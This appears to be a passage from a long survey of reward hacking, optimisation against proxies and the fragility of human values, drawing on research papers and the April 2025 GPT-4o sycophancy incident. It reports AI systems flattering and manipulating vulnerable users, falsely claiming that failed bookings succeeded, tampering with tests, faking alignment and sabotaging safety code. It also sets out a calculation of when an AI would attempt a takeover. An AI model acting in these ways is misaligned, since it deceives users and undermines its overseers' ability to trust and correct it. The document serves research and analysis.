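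These results are strong, but they use a very strict standard. A proxy that assigns the kitchen a value of 0.99 instead of 1 is hackable, yet a robot that maximises it still cleans all three rooms. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to harm. Their claim that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized" is too strong, because a hackable proxy can still satisfy the 2ε bound. They suggest ignoring misrankings that reduce true value by less than some small amount.

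Later researchers have relaxed the standard in other ways. *Correlated Proxies* calls it too restrictive and proposes counting behaviour as reward hacking only when true reward falls below a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. Under this version, an unhackable proxy guarantees only that raising the proxy above the reference policy's score will not lower true value. This is closer to what a developer needs to know.

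### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to show that dangerous goals are typical, which the existence proofs do not settle. They consider goals that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the goal, then the system learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that scores best.

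They measure catastrophe against two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result from competently pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences, which they expect to be far worse. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, changes that an incompetent agent could not get accepted.

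Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about true value that a goal must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(t, s)

Here *a* is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome. The threshold is *t*, and *s* is slightly above the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *t* and *s*. The factor 1/a arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. A goal that identifies only one safe outcome is little use if that outcome cannot be achieved, so the goal must also identify many alternatives.

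If t is 0.5, s is 0.001 and a is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. Human writing also contains information about what people value, so a developer would not have to get all the bits from such choices.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement is much larger, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. But their theorem depends on how much information it takes to pick out *some* safe outcome. If one outcome in 2^1,000 is safe, picking one out takes about 1,000 bits, even if a full description of it would take terabytes.

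The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real systems generalise, and a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes form independent groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Otherwise, the requirement could be much smaller. If a group contained a million outcomes, each with a separate one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the system could reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and 1/a would fall from a million to about 1.6.

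They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Unless the uninformed policies are all equally good, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation pressure will give a better result than the uninformed policy, however little information the designer supplies. This is another existence result and does not identify the right amount of pressure, but it is a reason to study designs that optimise less, such as quantilizers, which Cross and colleagues also recommend.

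The bound applies only to goals that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could instead keep learning what people want, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and accepting feedback as it acts. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* compared this with taking down a 12-digit phone number. People will usually get the number right if they write each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections, but will probably get it wrong if they try to memorise it all first. Nobody has yet proved a comparable guarantee for AI systems that learn this way. Many of today's systems fit neither description, because developers train them, stop early and then freeze their parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system acts as if it were still maximising a goal.

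## Evidence from trained and deployed AI systems

To find out where optimisation starts to do harm in a trained model, researchers have to measure true value repeatedly, whereas a theorem about proxies can take it as given. Asking people each time would be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a separate reward model in place of human judges.

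### Overoptimisation against a known standard

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true value. They used this "gold" model to score pairs of answers to the same prompt, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These smaller models were proxies for the gold model, much as a commercial reward model is a proxy for human judges. Finally, the researchers optimised a language model against one of the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

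The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas describe the gold score, R, in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. In both, R starts at 0.

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how quickly the harm builds up. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. If the formulas hold that far out, a developer who goes somewhat past the peak still has a better model than the one they started with.

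Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, so the fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula when they had sampled at most 1,000 answers per question (about 6 nats), and then used it to predict accurately what would happen with 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported and cannot be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

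Larger proxies held up better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Small reductions in β have a large effect because β appears in an exponent. If β fell from a third of α to a quarter, the peak would be 2.7 times as far out and twice as high.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially.

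Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not find the proxy's flaws noticeably sooner. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

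Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it achieved no more than stopping training early would have, though this result may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimisation pressure when the methods differ. The two methods looked much more alike at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

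Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen this in other experiments.

The gold model stands in for human judges, but it has the same architecture as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are. It may also misjudge the strange text that heavy optimisation produces, in which case part of the measured fall would be its own error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a further gap, between what human judges choose and what they really want, which their design leaves out. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary reward models produce a rise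 followed by a fall, but a developer cannot use it to predict where the peak would be for human users.

### Other methods, fresh data and exact checkers

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also describes these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The decline therefore also occurs without a separate reward model. Penalising long answers did not prevent it and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the flaws that training exploited. The judge in this study was again a model, GPT-4, rather than people.

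Developers can delay the decline by collecting new human judgements during training and building a new reward model from them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting training over a distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would raise the gold score by β·d·log k. At the distance where a single round would have peaked, two rounds would give a score 69% higher. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but they did not test either assumption over several rounds. The gain also cannot keep growing as rounds are added, because the formula fails when each round becomes very short.

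An exact checker has no learned score to exploit. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) left a 7-billion-parameter model unchanged and optimised the written instructions around it. The model had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. Optimising only the instructions about self-correction raised success on 134 new tasks from 64% to 76%. The gain came from sensible instructions, such as not repeating an action that had just failed and opening a closed container before reaching into it, and none of them exploited the checker.

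Doubling the number of trial runs from 32 to 64 gave 72%, which was not a statistically significant gain over the starting point. The difference between 76% and 72% may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues tested four groups of instructions and singled out the one with the best result, so the 76% may also be partly luck, a small-scale case of regressional Goodhart. On a second benchmark, a shopping task with a score that is easier to game, the optimiser found no change worth keeping. Nguyen and colleagues see this as welcome restraint, but 64 trial runs apply very little optimisation pressure, and a longer search might have found something to exploit.

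### Training on simulated users' approval

Thumbs-up ratings from users show what customers like and are free, whereas paid judges are expensive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

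The conversations with simulated users covered four situations. Some users talked about a temptation, such as drugs or violence, as they might to a therapist. Others asked for help with a booking, advice about trying something harmful for the first time, or an opinion on politics. The users could give good ratings to replies that were bad for them. For instance, a user who wanted to relapse gave a good rating to a reply that encouraged it.

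Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that users could not see and disliked being told about. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it asked whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

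Some users would probably not reward encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with two kinds of user, whose background descriptions suggested either a gullible, dependent person or an independent one. Only the gullible, dependent users rewarded harmful replies. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because treating all users alike would have lost approval from one group or the other.

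Harm to only 2% of users is hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when every user could be won over in harmful ways. When only 2% of users could be, the scores did not change.

The remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues added safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. They also used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This reduced some of the harm, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

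The researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user said. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence about its motives, but it suggests that someone monitoring the reasoning for openly hostile plans could miss the problem.

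The users in the experiment were simulated, so it shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies and their messages reveal who they are, but not how many such users exist. The two kinds of user also differed in obvious ways, although the model still singled out the susceptible ones when their descriptions did not call them gullible. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, so the effect was not specific to one small model. Trying to optimise over conversations of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harm, which Williams and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

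Paid judges should be harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. But it can still learn tricks that work on most people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real judges about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

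OpenAI made a milder version of this change to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 April 2025 it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data.

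Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

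OpenAI had tested the model in several ways before the release:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them identified sycophancy as the problem.

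OpenAI decided to go ahead because users responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new training signal because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well in the trial even if it had not become more useful. The expert testers, who were not relying on those ratings, came closest to noticing the fault.

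OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the measurements look good.

This is strong evidence that a deployed model became sycophantic while its approval ratings looked good, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change. OpenAI altered several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The account is also the company's own description of its mistake, and it does not measure how much the update harmed users.

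### Trials of flattering assistants

Randomised trials can separate the effects of flattery from those of everything else in an update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common flattery was. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and used only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. On average, 11 AI models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The human answers came largely from popular Reddit replies and advice columnists, so they reflect American norms and are not a neutral standard.

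The 2025 version describes two experiments. In one, participants imagined themselves as the person asking for advice about a dispute, then saw either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community. In the other, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers checked that their sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did.

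Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, in which participants talked every other day for three weeks to an assistant that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. In a separate study, people tried all three assistants without being told which was which, then chose one to continue with.

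| Trial | Participants | Response to the flattering assistant | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined dispute | 804 | Rated its answers 9% higher in quality | Willingness to repair the relationship 28% lower |
| Cheng and colleagues, own dispute | 800 | Rated its answers 9% higher in quality | Willingness to repair the relationship 10% lower |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | 1,364 | Felt more understood and found it more helpful | Satisfaction with social contacts 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral assistant |
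| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of assistant | 500 | 54.6% chose it over the two alternatives | Not measured |

In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the sycophantic assistant more highly even though it made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. It also made them more certain that they had been right, by 2 points on a 7-point scale for the imagined dispute and 1 point for a dispute of their own. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often.

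These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. The first compared flattery with replies that told people they were in the wrong, so the difference combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutral replies in an additional study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did and was no worse at seeing that person's point of view. The two teams asked different questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but criticism may account for a good part of the larger effect in the first experiment.

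The three-week trial found a small fall in satisfaction with real social contacts and no change in the time people spent with others. The fall seems to come from people comparing the assistant with those contacts. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives, but with the flattering assistant the gap was 0.13 points. The flattered group also became more willing to ask the AI for personal advice, and by the end were nearly as willing to turn to it as to friends and family. They did not become less intellectually humble or more likely to rate themselves above the average person.

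The trial also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's planned remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. Over the weeks, participants' sense of being understood grew faster with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one. A developer who asked users for their opinion of the assistant only after three weeks would still have favoured flattery.

Other evidence suggests that more flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with an assistant in one of four styles. They rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary assistant did about as well as the sycophantic ones on respect, satisfaction and trust. Training on ratings like these would mainly make a model less blunt, and would do little to make an ordinary assistant more flattering.

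Conversation length was also a poor indicator of flattery. Discussions with the objective assistant averaged 3.57 exchanges (a user's message and the reply to it), and those with the most sycophantic one averaged 3.28. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery because it increases engagement, but their participants only said that they were more likely to come back. Neither study shows whether they would return.

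AI models do not seem to be growing steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated a range of models for flattery and agreement and found no substantial trend over time, although developers continued to optimise their models throughout this period. The versions its researchers had instructed to be more sycophantic scored higher than any comparison model, so experiments that create flattery by instruction can exaggerate what people meet in ordinary products. Developers can also measure sycophancy and train against it, which theoretical models that assume a fixed proxy leave out.

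### Ranking posts by engagement

Long before chatbots became popular, social media companies ranked posts by predicted clicks, replies and shares, treating engagement as a proxy for what users want to see. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's feed by comparing the posts its algorithm chose for each participant with the posts that person would have seen in chronological order, and they asked participants about both sets.

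The algorithm, which optimised for engagement, chose more political posts expressing anger or hostility towards the other side than the chronological feed did, and participants said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. They did not prefer the political posts it chose, but they slightly preferred its selection overall.

Because each person judged both sets of posts, differences between users cannot explain the result. The audit also examined a real system instead of a simulation. But a chronological feed is only one possible alternative, and what people say about a post is itself a proxy for whether it was good for them. Ranking posts by stated preferences instead reduced anger and hostility but risked showing people fewer posts from the other side. The audit measured reactions to individual posts, so it cannot show how years of using such a feed affect someone.

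### Cheating by frontier models

Wang and colleagues rank the ways models exploit a score from shallow to deep. In the shallowest forms, a model uses flattery or padding to exploit surface features that evaluators like. Deeper forms include inventing a derivation for a guessed answer and playing on the biases of an AI judge. At the deepest level, a model tampers with the tests, logs or tools that produce its score, as models that write and run code can sometimes do. Wang and colleagues expect models to move towards the deeper forms as they become more capable.

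In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of frontier models, reported how much such cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust.

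GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough to produce a 24-fold difference between the two figures, which makes the uncorrected score nearly useless as a measure of ability. Training may have rewarded similar tricks, but a test of a finished model cannot separate that cause from others, such as unclear instructions. Telling cheating from an unusual but legitimate solution also requires judgement. The lower figure is still longer than a full working day, so the optimisation that may have taught the model to cheat also made it able to do a great deal of real work.

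In a study released in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. When the model began to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious requests and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in chat-like tests, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

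When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated just as readily but showed much less of the other misconduct. This comparison makes the study stronger evidence about causes than METR's measurement or the GPT-4o episode. However, the researchers had supplied the cheating methods and chosen tasks where those methods would work. The study therefore shows that cheating can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

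## Whether human values are a narrow target

OpenAI was able to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a model that cheats on some tasks still does useful work on others. Yudkowsky has long argued that even slightly wrong values would be disastrous in a far more powerful system. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail, including what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their moral views.

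The essay relies on years of his earlier writing and doesn't set out its argument in steps, but the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Human values have many parts, and it takes a lot of information to state them.
2. Some of these parts are critical. If a goal leaves out one of them and gets everything else right, a future optimised for that goal loses almost all its worth.
3. Intelligence does not bring these values with it. They came from the particular history of human evolution, and most possible minds would neither have them nor see any reason to adopt them.
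4. Worthwhile things come about because someone who values them works to produce them.
5. So unless whatever shapes the future has inherited human values reliably and in detail, the future will be almost worthless.

The conclusion allows for a future that does not look human. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. He expects a future like that if things go well, and something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips, if they go badly.

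To support premise 2, Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and repeats it forever. A mind that values the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, builds itself an experience machine and lives in it. A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

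Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of qualities, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. Yudkowsky adds that people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities. This suggests a wider target than his conclusion does, since such aliens could differ from humans in many other ways.

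Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind needs novelty only until it has found the best option. This is his reply to the objection to premise 3 that any capable mind would need something like boredom, because a mind that never tries anything new will miss better options. If a mind can choose among 1,000 kinds of day and wants only to have the best days it can, it can try all of them in under three years and then repeat the best one for the next million years. Human boredom is different because people want some novelty for its own sake. A mind with a practical goal might still have to keep inventing things, such as better spacecraft, but it would have no reason to make anyone's life more varied. Variety alone would not make a future good either, since even the digits of pi vary without ever settling into a repeating pattern.

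Premise 4 has at least one exception. Evolution has no values, yet it produced creatures that love, play and make music. Yudkowsky calls this a kind of moral miracle, though not a real one, because people judge evolution's results by standards that evolution gave them. The exception gives little reassurance about a powerful optimiser. Evolution is slow and wasteful, whereas a system that put all its resources into one goal would leave little room for anything else to develop.

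### Complex values and fragile values

Complexity is how much information it takes to state something, and fragility is how much value a small error destroys. Neither implies the other. A ten-digit telephone number contains only about 33 bits of information, but one wrong digit connects the caller to a stranger. A photograph can contain millions of bits and still be easy to recognise when 1% of its pixels are wrong.

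Yudkowsky compares human values to a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits of his number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to him, and he thinks a goal that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value. The comparison explains well what it would mean for values to be fragile, but it isn't evidence that they are. Telephone companies give similar numbers to unrelated people, whereas whether similar goals lead to unrelated futures is the point in dispute.

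Yudkowsky's thought experiments don't settle the question either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that they all involve rather specific kinds of slight difference from human values. Each leaves out a whole value, as the designer who forgot autonomy did, instead of stating every value a little inaccurately. Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's broader claim that if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. How rapidly would depend on the form of the definition. One random change can stop a computer program from running, while one small change to a large neural network usually makes almost no difference.

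Carlsmith finds that the best candidate for a general argument is extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong goal may track true value closely among familiar options, but a very powerful system searches a much larger space, where the two may be unrelated. The option that scores highest on the wrong goal would then be worth about as much as one picked at random, and most people place no value on a random arrangement of matter.

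Carlsmith says that this argument is not conclusive, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the relationship breaks down. The results on heavy-tailed error partly answer this. When the error is independent of true value, strong optimisation brings true value back to the level of a random option only if the error's tail is heavy enough. The 2026 theorems on fragility show that disastrous near-misses exist, but they don't show that a developer is likely to produce one.

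### Claims that people run together

In another 2024 essay, Carlsmith separates several claims that are often called value fragility. One concerns whether two people with slightly different feelings and convictions would reach the same values after enough reflection or end up far apart. If many starting points lead to the same values, a developer only has to get close to them and can leave the rest to reflection. Carlsmith guesses that slightly different versions of the same person would often converge.

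Values that differ even slightly after reflection might lead to very different futures once powerful agents optimise for them. Carlsmith calls this value fragility, and it does not hold for every pair of values. Someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied in a world run by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would get very little of what it wants in theirs. Someone who cares above all that nobody suffers has little to fear from a universe of paperclips or rocks. An agent can also make its own future better for others by giving some weight to what they want, but only if the weight is large enough to affect its decisions and the agent understands what they want.

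The fears also depend on real agents optimising hard enough for small differences to matter. An AI system might get 99% of what it wants with few resources and care very little about the rest. It might care about how it behaves as well as the results, or care only about the next few days. Carlsmith thinks the paperclip example leads people to overlook these possibilities. Paperclips are so far from human values that even a half-hearted paperclip maker produces almost nothing people want. But a system with a slightly odd idea of honesty would act much like an honest one in ordinary situations, and might differ badly only in extreme ones.

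Carlsmith shares some of the common intuition that the danger would be smaller if power were spread among many agents with different values, but he cannot find a strong argument for it. If a thousand AI systems divided up the universe and each filled its part with a different kind of office equipment, people would be no better off than if paperclips filled all of it.

Others find hope in how societies already treat people with unusual values. A completely selfish person lives among billions who do not share their aims and could easily overpower them. Yet laws and moral norms let this person keep some property and live more or less as they like. The example shows that people can do well without controlling the future. But the selfish person benefits from norms that humans developed when most of them needed each other's cooperation. It takes a further argument to show that AI systems would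 extend the same protection to people who had nothing to offer or threaten them with.

### What an argument for AI takeover needs

Value fragility matters most in arguments about what happens after an AI system takes control. A superintelligent system could have any goal, but this does not show that it would have a bad one, just as a gun can fire in any direction and people can still aim it. Value fragility is meant to fill this gap in the argument by showing that the range of acceptable goals is so small that developers would probably miss it.

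An argument that a system would *try* to take control may not depend on the fragility of human values. Suppose the system could take control with almost no risk, and had so many ways to do it that at least one would be compatible with any scruples it had. Even if it would get 99% of what it wanted in a world run by humans, it could gain the last 1% by taking over. In principle, the same reasoning applies to a system with excellent values, unless those values include an objection to taking control. Some early proposals for aligned AI planned for a benevolent ruler that would not let humans stop it.

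When a takeover is difficult, fragility matters again, this time because the AI system's choice depends on how much it values a future shaped by human goals. Let success be worth 1 to the system, failure 0, and a peaceful life under human control s. An attempt with probability p of success is then worthwhile only if p is greater than s. A system that values the human future almost as much as its own, with s at 0.95, needs a better than 95% chance of success. If it regards the human future as nearly worthless, with s at 0.02, it would attempt a takeover with a 3% chance.

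This gives people two ways to reduce the danger without getting the system's values exactly right. They can make an attempt more likely to fail, which lowers p. They can also raise s by making credible commitments to give AI systems some of what those systems want. Carlsmith favours exploring such commitments and points out that people already rely on similar arrangements with one another. The calculation leaves out any reluctance the system has to lie or do harm during an attempt, which could stop it from making one even when p is high.

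### Learned faces and learned values

In 2019, Katja Grace questioned whether small errors in an AI system's values would be as ruinous as the thought experiments suggest. Someone who describes a face in writing may well forget the nostrils. A model trained on many photographs is unlikely to, and the faces it produces usually look like faces even though its idea of a face is imperfect. Grace thinks that forgetting to say consciousness is good is a similar error, the kind people make when they write a list, so a system that learned its values from examples might be wrong in much less destructive ways.

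She also doubted that the system's first values would be final. If AI gains influence gradually, people can correct its values along the way, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. AI should also be compared with the institutions that shape the future now, which are themselves poorly aligned with what people want, rather than with perfection.

The main reply to the example of faces is that producing a passable face is a much easier test than producing the image that scores highest as a face. A generator that imitates photographs stays close to ordinary faces. When researchers adjust an image freely to maximise the response of part of a recognition network, they tend to get noise and meaningless fine patterns. They get recognisable pictures by adding constraints that keep the image natural. So a network that judges ordinary images well can still be useless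 as a target for unlimited optimisation.

This reply weakens Grace's analogy for a system that maximises its learned idea of a good future. It matters less for a system that imitates decent behaviour, or one that chooses among plans people might have proposed themselves. Most of today's language models fall in between, because developers first train them to imitate human writing and then train them to get high scores.

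Another reply is that nobody has defined what a "slightly" wrong value is. Two goals that look close to a person may be far apart in the terms an AI system uses, or the reverse. Grace's defenders answer that machine learning is very good at finding useful measures of similarity, which is how it came to recognise speech and images when hand-written rules could not. But a system can predict images accurately without grouping them as people do, and the difference might go unnoticed until someone relied on the system.

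Part of this dispute is about how much assurance people should demand. One side predicts what training will probably produce, while the other wants a way to check the result and compares AI safety to designing the longest bridge ever built. The record of shorter bridges may suggest that a longer one will stand, but a responsible engineer would still model the loads before building it. Both sides could be right if learned values would probably be good enough but nobody could yet show that they were.

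Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed this exchange and concluded that many of the participants were answering different questions. He treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes when a starting condition changes. The answer depends on which condition changes and on what happens next. It can differ between altering the goal of a system that maximises it without limit, giving that same flawed goal to a quantilizer, and altering the training data of a system that learns its goal. Someone who expects a single powerful maximiser and someone who expects many weaker systems under human supervision can therefore agree about human values and still disagree about whether they are fragile.

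Turner also points out that Yudkowsky's original claim, that the future will go badly unless something with roughly human values steers it, is not specifically about AI. People could do the steering themselves, including through AI systems that accept correction. Turner relies on competition for resources to get from "nobody is optimising for human values" to "almost nothing of worth". A decent world uses up matter and energy that most other goals could also use. The same mechanism emptied the town's water supply in the example based on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and it has the same exceptions, such as a goal that is easy to satisfy or does not need what people need.

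### What language models have shown

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models had already weakened the case for a narrow target. Earlier writers had stressed how hard it would be to write a function that could tell good outcomes from bad ones. GPT-4 could tell them apart fairly reliably in ordinary situations. It would answer no if asked whether an explosion is an acceptable way to get an elderly woman out of a burning building, even though no one had listed the ways a rescue can go wrong. A developer could use judgements like these to specify human values far better than a handwritten list would.

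Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligent system to *understand* human values, but doubted that anyone could make it care about those values. People know what natural selection favoured, yet few take this as a reason to have as many children as possible. Similarly, a system could describe human morality perfectly and still act on different motives.

Barnett had anticipated this. He was claiming that developers could now get a usable statement of human values out of a machine before it became dangerously capable, not that GPT-4 cared about people or that anyone had expected AI to remain ignorant of those values. On this narrower point he has the stronger argument. In 2009 it was reasonable to think that programmers would have to supply the values one by one, but by 2023 a model could supply most of them from what it had read.

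Two problems remain. A system that judges ordinary outcomes well may still misjudge the outcome that scores highest among billions, as the recognition networks illustrate. A good specification also has to shape the goals the system acquires in training. Developers train language models to act on their judgements as well as state them, and the models usually do so in ordinary use. This is some evidence that knowledge of human values and the motive to follow them can develop together, though it comes from situations in which the systems had limited power.

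Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book that training will not produce the right motives. Different drives can lead to the same behaviour in training, as with the maze runner that learned to head for one corner. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar when sweet food was a good source of energy. Once people understood chemistry, they invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but contain almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for could not easily have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to develop similarly strange drives, and think that free and healthy humans would almost never be the most efficient way to satisfy them.

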